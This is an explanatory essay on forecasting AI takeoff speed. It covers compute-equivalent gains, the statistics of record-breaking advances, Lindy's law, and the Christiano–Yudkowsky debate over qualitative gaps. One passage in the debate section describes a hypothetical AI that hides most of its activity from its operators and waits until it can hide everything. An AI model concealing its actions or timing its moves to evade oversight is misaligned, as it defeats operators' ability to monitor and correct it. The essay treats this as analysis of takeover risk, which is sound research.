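# Why the size of the next AI advance is hard to predict, and what that means for takeoff speed

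## What a qualitative advance is and why its size matters for takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates of how long this would last differ enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the source of much of the debate's vocabulary, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out these durations. The length matters because it limits how much time people have to notice and correct a problem, and it affects whether whoever gets there first gains a lead that nobody else can close.

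One common reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the belief that current AI lacks something. A *qualitative advance* is a change of method or a new kind of ability, rather than the same method with more computing power. On this view, if AI is one such advance away from general intelligence, whoever makes it will jump far ahead. How far depends on how much the advance improves AI, and nobody can test a method before it is found.

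### Trend, speed and timing

People who disagree about takeoff often disagree about several things at once: whether progress will depart from its past trend, how fast takeoff will be, and how soon it will start.

A break in trend is a *discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) uses the term for any single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what its past would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Ratings of chess programs, for instance, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. The size depends on how the old trend is extended, which is a matter of judgment. Any measure that starts from zero, such as the number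 of scooters of a new brand, shows an infinite jump on its first day, so AI Impacts handles those cases separately.

Takeoff speed is the steepness of the curve, whether or not the curve has a break in it. An economy whose growth rate rises as it gets bigger can go from slow to explosive growth without a break in the curve. The chess jump was a real discontinuity, but it changed very little outside computer chess.

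Knowing how soon takeoff will come doesn't answer either of the other questions. Someone might expect human-level AI in forty years and then a takeoff that lasts a week, or human-level AI in two years and then a decade of fairly orderly improvement.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed the best-known test for telling slow takeoff from fast. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A fast takeoff would be even more unusual by historical standards. AI Impacts looked for past periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It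 found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the data are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming.

Christiano's test has a weakness because output can lag far behind ability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. As a made-up example, suppose AI drives 1% of the economy and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. If total output starts at 100, it rises to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year stretch. The test therefore classes this as a fast takeoff, even though AI followed one smooth curve throughout.

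Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for fast takeoff since the 2000s, has a different objection to the doubling test. In his exchange with Christiano (2021), he expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year right up until AI kills everyone, partly because regulation keeps weaker AI from affecting output at all. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little for the economy if approval takes up most of the time. So the doubling test measures AI's capabilities poorly, though it is a reasonable measure of AI's impact on the world.

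### How to put a number on an advance

To measure ability more directly, we need a few terms from machine learning. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model gave the correct next piece a probability of about one in ten, on a geometric average.

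More training compute reliably lowers the loss, so we can measure a new method by how much compute it saves. If the old method needs 30 units of compute to reach some level of loss and the new one needs only 10, the new method's *compute-equivalent gain* is 30 ÷ 10, or 3×. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for improvements that developers add after the main training run. They take a model trained with compute *C*, add the improvement, and ask how much training compute *C′* the model would have needed to do as well without it. The gain is *C′/C*.

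Very different advances can be compared by estimating how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does this for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It compares o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with its predecessor GPT-4o, and estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. On three tests of science and mathematics, the estimated gain for early reasoning models was on the order of 10×.

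The size of an advance can depend on the task, so it may have to be stated task by task. InstructGPT was OpenAI's method for fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it gave a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions and more than 130× on some other language tests, but no gain on many more.

The size of the gain can also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function *f(C)*, where the new method with compute *C/f(C)* does as well as the old method with compute *C*. In the small example, *C* is 30 and *f(C)* is 3. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and reports a gain of 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. An advance whose gain changes with compute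 in this way is *scale-dependent*. If the old method can't reach the target with any amount of compute, the gain has no finite value, and that may be the case people have in mind when they talk about a missing kind of ability.

In ordinary cases, one can roughly convert a gain into years of past progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that training compute for notable models grew about 4× a year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on these figures it grows about 40× a year. At that rate, a 10× advance is worth seven or eight months of progress, and a 1,000× advance is worth a little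 under two years. If efficiency grows 2× a year instead, the 1,000× advance is worth about 3.3 years.

I wouldn't rely heavily on these conversions, since some of the measured efficiency gain probably appeared only because compute was growing at the same time. They do show that measuring a discontinuity in years makes a given jump look smaller when the trend is steeper, even though two years of very fast progress arriving in one week would be a considerable shock.

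### The argument from a missing ingredient

With these terms in hand, the qualitative-gap argument runs as follows:

1. Current AI lacks some ingredient of general intelligence.
2. The ingredient is worth a great deal: AI that has it is far more capable than AI that lacks it, for the same compute.
3. Its value arrives at once, and not through weak early versions that each deliver part of the benefit.
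4. So once someone finds it, AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

A recent version comes from Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a future kind of AI built on a yet-to-be-discovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which would need very little training compute by the standards of language models. He takes the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. AI Impacts describes an older, related argument called "one algorithm": if intelligence is conceptually simple, people might discover it in a handful of steps or even one, and if it is also valuable, each step would be big.

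Most of the disagreement is over whether a useful weak version comes first. Christiano thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version before anybody builds the full version, while Yudkowsky answers that a precursor with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95% of the ability. Even if Yudkowsky is right and an ingredient really is missing, a fast takeoff doesn't follow, because that ingredient could arrive all at once and yield only a 3× improvement.

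Reasoning models are one example. GPT-4o lacked the trained habit of long reasoning, OpenAI found a way to supply it, and the gain on Epoch AI's three tests was about 10×. That is a large advance, but it fell well short of carrying AI from human level to far beyond it. The gain could be measured because there were models with and without the habit to compare. Nobody can train a model with an ingredient that hasn't been found, or plot its curve against the existing one, so the claim that such an ingredient is worth a great deal depends on a number nobody has measured.

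The human brain shows that a certain level of ability is possible with a certain amount of hardware, which gives us some idea of the total distance between current AI and that level. But we can't use it to predict how much of that distance one discovery will cover, or how much other methods will have covered by the time somebody makes the discovery.

The next advance could still be large, even though most past ones were modest. In its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research group Forethought points out that a scale-dependent algorithm might give a 3× gain if found today and a 100× gain if found later, when training runs are larger, so the size of the jump would depend partly on when it is found. And if different algorithms start to help at different amounts of compute, the ones that have already helped are a less reliable guide to those still to come. Forethought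 treats this as weak evidence against projecting past rates forward. That seems about right to me, because it widens the range of possible sizes without showing whether a large or small advance is more likely.

### A jump to human level and a jump beyond it

Even if we knew the size of an advance, we would not know how capable AI would be before or after it. A 1,000× advance from a low level might bring AI only to about human ability, which is where takeoff begins.

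Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the two halves of the problem *sudden emergence* and *explosive aftermath* in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). Sudden emergence is a jump to AGI, in which a very capable system appears abruptly after a long period when AI systems are mostly inconsequential. Explosive aftermath is a jump from AGI to superintelligence (ability far above any human's), in which AI improves extremely rapidly once the first highly capable system exists. The phrase "hard takeoff" can mean either, as Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* notes, so two people who say they believe in it can expect quite different futures.

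In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020, Garfinkel observed that classic accounts of AI risk often assume a "brain in a box" that appears over a day or a month in a world where AI has had little effect, and argue at length only about what happens next. He contrasted this with a smooth expansion, in which AI takes over more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of it, so there would be no distinct moment when AI reaches human level. In that world, people would also be likely to see small failures before large ones.

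Language models already do too much useful work to fit the "inconsequential systems" part of Garfinkel's story. Someone who thinks they lack the core ingredient can still expect a jump, but from a higher starting point. That jump might end at roughly human ability, which would be sudden emergence but not a fast takeoff. For a fast takeoff, the ingredient has to do one of two further things.

A qualitative advance might be so valuable that it alone takes AI from below the human range to above it. The compute-equivalent gain matters most in this case.

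Or it might start a *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves the algorithms that make AI, and the better AI then improves them faster. AI Impacts notes that this isn't strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one from the outside. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on the return to research effort, meaning how much software progress each increase in effort produces. Epoch AI puts the threshold at a return of 1, and estimates fall on both sides.

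An unknown advance could act through either route, and a large gain on one needn't mean a large effect on the other. For example, a method could make training 1,000× more efficient for predicting text but leave AI no better at choosing which experiment to run. It would cause a large discontinuity in pretraining loss but might do little for the loop. Another method might improve training efficiency by only 3× but fix whatever stops AI from carrying a research project through without human help. On a chart where training efficiency rises 10× a year, that gain would look like about six months of ordinary progress, but it could be the advance that starts the takeoff.

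## What can be known about a discovery before it is made

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that laws or trends in history reveal its future course. Marx was one of his main examples. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the short version from Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* in five steps:

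1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. McDonough illustrates it with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and finite resources but couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a version in which no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. For AI, this means that someone who could describe the missing ingredient fully enough to calculate its effects could build it.

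Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets step 2 from a definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody can have it now, but that doesn't show there is any left to gain. Likewise, students can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The objection is logically sound but matters little for AI, where there is plainly a lot left to discover. A more useful reply, which the article mentions but sets aside, is that people can foresee an invention in outline. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Popper himself conceded that his argument doesn't refute some social predictions, such as an economic theory's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

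The size of a future advance is partly predictable. Nobody can calculate the exact gain from a method they can't describe, but forecasters can estimate how often gains of different sizes occur. Seismologists can similarly estimate how often large earthquakes occur without knowing where the next one will strike. If one in ten past advances in AI produced a gain of 10× or more, a forecaster might give the next one a 10% chance of being that large.

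Popper would have called this a trend and not a law, and he warned that trends can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. He thought unconditional long-range predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, where astronomers can predict eclipses. AI research is hardly stationary, since both the computing power researchers use and AI's share of the work have grown quickly. A forecast based on the sizes of past advances is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that whatever produced them will keep working in about the same way.

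### Yudkowsky on insight

Yudkowsky reached a similar view by another route in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the post "The Weak Inside View", he sorted prediction problems into three kinds. If someone can predict every piece precisely, as with the path of the first moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before (the strong inside view). If the problem resembles many earlier ones with similar causes, they do better to assume it will go roughly as those did (the outside view). For something new, with different causes, he thought neither method works. The remaining option is the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

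He put his own theory of intelligence in the last group. It might let him say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. He doubted that he could predict how long an AI would take to solve various problems even with perfect reasoning, because the answer might depend on "features of an unexplored solution space".

His main example was Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. Human engineers produce that trend, so if minds that ran a million times faster took over, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had held. This is a strong argument about what happens once AI can do the research, but it doesn't show how large an advance will get AI to that point. And if the weak inside view gives only the direction of a change, it can't establish that a missing ingredient has a large effect, unless there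 is a separate reason that favors a large effect over a small one.

Hanson relied more on the outside view. He had extrapolated from four past transitions (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) to a fifth that would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. He told Yudkowsky there was between a quarter and a half chance that the series wouldn't continue. This seems a reasonable way to use a trend, since it allows a substantial chance that the trend will fail.

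In another essay from the exchange, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Discoveries can also lead to other discoveries. Farming led to regular trade, then to debt records, and then to writing. He thought it very difficult to predict which discoveries would do this. He also noted that economists rarely measure how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one, because discoveries are all different and have no common unit. Compute-equivalent gain now provides a rough common unit, but it covers only a method's direct effects and leaves out whatever the method leads to.

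The same essay describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. With the 57th layer in place and the control rod far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. An addition of ordinary size can have a very large effect if it pushes a system over a threshold. The Issawiki page *Lumpiness* argues that AI progress could likewise consist entirely of small insights and still jump when one of them completes a set.

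But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Fermi had a model and calculated the critical layer in advance. General warnings about surprises don't show where a particular forecast goes wrong. Another commenter replied that Hanson had no such model either, only an analogy between a few historical events. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could calculate the size of an AI advance beforehand, the way Fermi calculated the critical layer.

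### Why a method's value stays hidden

Even a researcher who has just found a new method may not know how useful it is, partly because that depends on the other methods in use.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that method A cuts the compute needed for training by 2× on its own and method B cuts it by 3×. If they fix unrelated problems, together they cut it by 6×. If they fix the same problem, they might cut it by only 3× together, so A would add nothing for a lab that already has B. But if each makes the other work better, they might cut it by 30× together. In that case, whichever method is discovered second looks like the breakthrough, because B gives a further 15× if A came first, and A gives a further 10× if B came first.

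Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the overlapping case with a parable in which creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until their special cases cover almost everything they meet. General addition is a much deeper ability, but by then it would bring them almost no advantage. Something similar could happen with AI if language models pick up enough special abilities before anyone finds a general core of intelligence. Yudkowsky's example of the opposite case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it evolved, so most of its value came later.

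A method's value can also depend on scale. Labs can test a method on a small model with little compute, but the test can understate the value of a method that helps more at larger scale. If a method gives a 2× gain in the test and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it will give a 32× gain in a training run 10,000 times larger.

The same advance can also look like steady progress or a discontinuity, depending on the length of the tasks used to measure it. Suppose a new method raises the chance that an AI gets one step of a task right from 90% to 99%, a 10% improvement. On tasks with ten steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the success rate rises from 35% to 90%. On tasks with fifty steps, it rises from about 0.5% to 60%, more than a hundredfold increase.

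### How often the record falls, and by how much

A forecaster who knows none of these things can still treat the sizes of advances as draws from an unknown distribution. Past and future advances are *exchangeable* if every ordering of their sizes is equally likely.

If 19 past advances and the next one are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all the others. With *n* past advances, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) notes that this follows from symmetry alone. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, as long as ties don't occur.

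Although each of the next 20 advances has only a 5% chance of beating all of the first 19, the chance that at least one of them does is 20/39, or 51%. But records become rarer as the list grows. *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that their average number rises only logarithmically, from about 3.6 in the first 20 draws to 7.5 in the first 1,000.

How far a new record exceeds the old one does depend on the distribution, particularly on its tail, which covers rare, large values. *Records in a changing world* divides record values into three classes, according to whether the distribution has an upper limit, an exponential-like tail or a power-law tail. The power-law case is the one that could produce enormous jumps.

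The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an advance is larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. Here *m* is the smallest possible size and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. Among advances that beat the current record *r*, the share larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ ÷ (*m*/*r*)ᵃ = (*r*/*x*)ᵃ, which is the same distribution starting at *r* instead of *m*. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives its mean as *a*/(*a* − 1) times the starting point. So the average record-breaker is 1.5 times the old record if *a* is 3, and 3 times if *a* is 1.5. If *a* is 1 or less, the average has no finite value.

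The table compares several distributions, given an old record of 12×. The exponential distribution has a scale of 3, so record-breakers exceed the old record by 3 on average, however high the old record is.

| Distribution of sizes | Average record-breaker | Median record-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a maximum of 15× | 13.5× | 13.5× |
| Exponential, with a scale of 3 | 15× | 14.1× |
| Pareto, *a* = 3 | 18× | 15.1× |
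| Pareto, *a* = 1.5 | 36× | 19× |
| Pareto, *a* = 1 | no finite value | 24× |

The medians differ much less than the averages. Even with *a* = 1, half of all record-breakers are no more than twice the old record, and the average is infinite only because of very rare, extremely large advances. The chance that a record-breaker is at least ten times the old record is 10⁻ᵃ, or 0.1% for *a* = 3, about 3% for *a* = 1.5 and 10% for *a* = 1.

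A heavy tail in compute multiples becomes a thin one in years of progress, because years of progress are proportional to the logarithm of the multiple. If effective compute grows 40× a year and *a* is 1, each new record beats the old one by an infinite multiple on average, but by only a little over three months of progress. The three-month average is more relevant if AI's abilities improve by similar amounts with each doubling of compute. It isn't very reassuring if there is a threshold like Fermi's, since three months of progress might be enough to cross it.

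### Why a short record can't settle the tail

To use any of this, a forecaster has to estimate *a*, and 19 advances are too few to do that precisely. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a formula for the standard error, which is about *a*/√*n* for the exponent as defined here. With 19 advances and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.34, and two standard errors either way give a range from about 0.8 to 2.2. If *a* is 2.2, the average record-breaker is 1.8 times the old record, but if *a* is 0.8, the average is infinite. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 advances.

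In practice it is worse than that. Clauset and colleagues point out that a power law often applies only above some minimum size, so the smaller advances on the list may say nothing about the tail. They also warn that data can rarely, if ever, prove that a quantity follows a power law at all. They tested 24 data sets that people had conjectured to follow one, and in some cases they ruled it out. (The record of past technologies offers more data, though from other fields.)

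Uncertainty about *a* raises the expected size of a record-breaker. The average, *a*/(*a* − 1) times the old record, climbs steeply as *a* falls towards 1, so lowering *a* by a given amount increases the average more than raising *a* by the same amount reduces it. If *a* is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the two averages are 6 and 2.25 times the old record, and their mean is about 4.1, compared with 3 when *a* is known to be 1.5. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (2016) works out the general case.

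This does not mean that the next advance will probably be huge. Nothing in AI can improve without limit, so there must be a cap, which makes the average finite. With *a* = 1 and a cap at 1,000 times the old record, the average record-breaker is 6.9 times the old record. With a cap at a million times, it is 13.8. The average therefore depends on a cap that nobody knows, but the chance of a record on the next draw is still 5%.

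That 5% assumes exchangeability, which may not hold. Researchers may find the largest gains first, so later ones are smaller, or larger training runs and AI research assistants may make later advances bigger. Suppose the sizes follow a Fréchet distribution, which is smooth and heavy-tailed, with a tail exponent of 1.5. If typical sizes grow by 5% from each advance to the next, the chance that the twentieth advance is the largest so far rises from 5% to about 9%. If they shrink at the same rate, it falls to about 2%. Nineteen past advances are too few to detect either trend reliably.

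People who believe in a qualitative gap think the missing ingredient differs in kind from past advances, so its size isn't drawn from the same distribution. Yudkowsky makes this objection to extending a trend past a change in its causes, and he may be right. If he is, the 5% no longer applies, but no other number follows from his objection.

### When the next advance might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responded to people who say that language models can't become AGI and that AGI must therefore be far off. He argued that even if AI needs another advance as big as the transformer, there is a 25% chance of getting one within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, he estimated a 25% chance within five years.

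Both figures come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The transformer dates from 2017 and still had no successor of similar importance in 2026, nine years later, so the law suggests a wait of nine more. If 2026 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the transformer and its successor, the chance that the successor arrives within *t* years is *t*/(9 + *t*). That gives 25% at three years, 50% at nine and 75% at twenty-seven. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, had lasted sixteen years, so the same reasoning gives a 25% chance that its successor arrives within a little over five years.

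His figures are based on a median wait of nine years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) states the law using the average wait, and derives a power law for lifetimes from it. If nine years is the average, there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within about 1.4 years and a 50% chance that it ends within 3.7. Both readings of the law are reasonable, but the resulting waits differ by more than a factor of two.

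The choice of starting date makes an even larger difference. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024. Someone who thinks that was as important as the transformer would count from 2024 and get a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months. The timing estimate therefore depends on a judgment about the size of past advances.

The rule also excludes very little. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron (an early layered neural network), it would have given a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years. The next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. This doesn't refute the rule, which would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, but a forecast that fits such different outcomes isn't a strong guide.

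Alexander treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait for a new paradigm. New paradigms may get harder to find, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for this, and he expects AI's own contributions to speed up the search. But the wait could be longer if, as he also expects, leading labs avoid risky new paradigms for as long as language models keep improving with scale, since people usually take longer to find something they aren't looking for.

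He also argues that a new paradigm would take effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and labs spent most of that time scaling up. They already have the computing power now, so a new method could go quickly from discovery to a very large training run. That would shorten the period in which only weak versions exist, making a jump more likely. Alexander nevertheless expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to continue at the same rate. He bases this on how past paradigms allowed scaling to continue. The Lindy calculation doesn't support this expectation, because it contains no information about rates of improvement.

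To get from his estimate to the chance of a very large advance, a forecaster also needs to assume how quickly larger advances become rarer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an advance at least as big as the transformer arrives within three years, and that its size follows a Pareto tail with exponent *a* and doesn't depend on when it arrives. The chance that it is at least ten times as big as the transformer is then 25% × 10⁻ᵃ, or about 0.8% if *a* is 1.5, 2.5% if *a* is 1, and 8% if *a* is 0.5. If the transformer cut the compute needed by 29×, the higher of Gundlach and colleagues' two figures, an advance ten times as big would cut it by 290×, which is about a year and a half of progress at 40× a year.

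## The dispute over qualitative gaps

The odds calculated so far assume that the next advance in AI comes from the same distribution as earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Byrnes think the advance that matters will be far larger than that distribution suggests. Hanson, Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, think it probably won't be. Nobody can measure an advance that hasn't happened yet, so the two sides argue about what else would have to be true for a large jump to happen.

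### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one could already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The better one would therefore arrive in a world that had already changed, and would have only a modest advantage over its predecessor.

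He supports this with an argument about investment. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would have been worth spending half that sum on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because its owner would have collected six months of enormous profits. A large jump would mean that investors had passed up those profits.

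Yudkowsky grants that people can nearly always find a precursor if they look hard enough, but his remark about a system with 19 of the 20 key insights is about what the precursor can do. A technology has to produce an ability, the ability has to produce an effect on the world, and either step can be abrupt. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was a slower version of it. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

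He also gives an example from AI. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so a slight improvement in its ability to hide may completely change its behaviour.

These cases show that a small difference in technology can make a large difference in effect, which is all Yudkowsky meant them to show. He offered his scenarios as counterexamples to a rule and warned people not to treat any one of them as his forecast. But Christiano was making a claim about what usually happens, and a few counterexamples don't show how often exceptions occur. He replied that batteries, solar panels, robots and AI benchmarks improve gradually almost every year, so anyone who forecasts them well must expect most years to be boring. Yudkowsky therefore needs to explain why we should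 expect a jump in AGI but not in batteries.

Yudkowsky answered that gradualist arguments sound plausible and then fail. He said Apple could have paid almost anything for a successor 90% as good as Steve Jobs and couldn't find one, even though there are billions of people to choose from and their brains are very alike. Christiano thought the example had little to do with how technologies improve. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, added that Apple's share price seemed very healthy. The example is also weak because a lab that wants a slightly worse model can train one with less compute, but Apple had no way to produce someone slightly worse than Jobs.

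The "secret sauce" version of the argument is harder to dismiss. It holds that the missing ingredient is *universality*, the ability to keep learning on its own until, given enough time, a system reaches any level of ability. On this view, no amount of effort can make up for a lack of universality. Christiano replies that if universality is so useful, developers will give up speed and money to get it as early as they can, so the first universal AIs will be weak. He suspected in 2018 that people could already build one, but that nobody had because it would be too slow to be worth having.

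Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general AI would be cruder than a chimpanzee's brain, but he disputed how long it would stay weak. Once a lab sees an exciting result, it can run the system with 100 times as much compute. A newly general AI could also begin with skills that early humans never had, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore agree that a weak version comes first but disagree about whether that stage lasts five years or five weeks. Christiano's argument about profits only works if the stage lasts long enough for someone to sell the weak version.

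Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the example of Fermi's reactor, in which a tiny change determined whether the reaction died out or kept growing.

The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* objects that this threshold gives no information about speed. The reactor's two-minute doubling time came from how quickly neutrons cause further fissions, and there is no reason for AI research to share that timescale. For its own estimate, the essay assumes that AI has taken 80 years of research by the time one system can match all the world's AI researchers, and that this system adds one more year's worth each year. Its software would then improve by 1/80, or 1.25%, a year and take more than half a century to double.

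The objection is right, but the estimate depends heavily on how progress is measured. The essay counts progress in years of research, so each year adds proportionally less than the one before. Progress can also be measured by training efficiency. One of Epoch AI's lower estimates is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a system that only matched today's researchers would double efficiency in about eight months, rather than half a century. The essay's estimate also leaves out running the system faster or in many copies.

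### Cheap secrets in a crowded field

Christiano's second argument doesn't depend on anything about intelligence. He thinks that important technologies generally take a lot of work, and that the more valuable an improvement would be, the more people are already looking for it. In a large industry such as semiconductors or machine learning, a small idea with a huge effect should be very rare, because somebody would already have found it. He thinks the Wright brothers fit this pattern. Their first aeroplane was worth so little commercially that hardly anyone was competing with them, and flight became important only after much more work by a whole industry.

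Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work. He doubted that the work always takes billions of dollars, since core research teams often stop improving once they reach about fifty people. He also doubted that an unfinished version always covers its costs. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added that even a perfectly efficient market can't price in a fact about nature that nobody has discovered.

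Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, concedes more than Yudkowsky does. He accepts that, in very profitable technologies, people rarely make a sudden breakthrough that they could have made many years earlier. His examples of exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. An idea can take a very long time to find even if it is simple once somebody has it. Byrnes also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved even though it had carried a million-dollar prize for years.

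Some people reply that language models will find the next paradigm themselves, which would make it part of the ordinary process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects the models to help only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If they do more than that, AI would already be doing much of the research when the new paradigm arrived. He doubts this would matter much to his case, because his concern is what happens afterward.

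AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that a jump in a technical measure brings a jump in value for money. Suppose guns that fire at just over 500 metres a second are a hundred times more useful than guns that fire at just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres a second would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach 500. Muzzle speed would jump, but the new guns would cost so much more that value for money would rise far less than a hundredfold. Nuclear weapons seem to be an example. Explosive power per kilogram jumped, but it is not obvious that destruction per dollar did.

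This works when people can see the threshold and aim for it, as the gun makers can with 500 metres a second. In AI, nobody knows which idea would supply the missing ingredient or how much it would be worth, so investors can't bid up the cost of that idea.

Far more people work on AI now than when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, so important improvements to language model training that are easy to find should be rarer. But most of these people work on language models. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to come from people who experiment with small models that few others care about, and that part of the field is much less crowded. Christiano's argument from crowding is therefore strong evidence against a sudden jump from an overlooked improvement to current methods, but weaker evidence against one from somewhere else.

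### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Before there were capable language models, much of this debate was about the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

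Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, without handcrafted features, and ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program.

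Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero fitted his side of the 2008 debate much better than Hanson's. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over the centuries and did better without it. One lab had pulled well ahead of everyone else, whereas Hanson had expected innovators to depend on parts that many companies develop and sell to one another. MIRI also emphasises the speed of the gain, which did not require the program to redesign itself.

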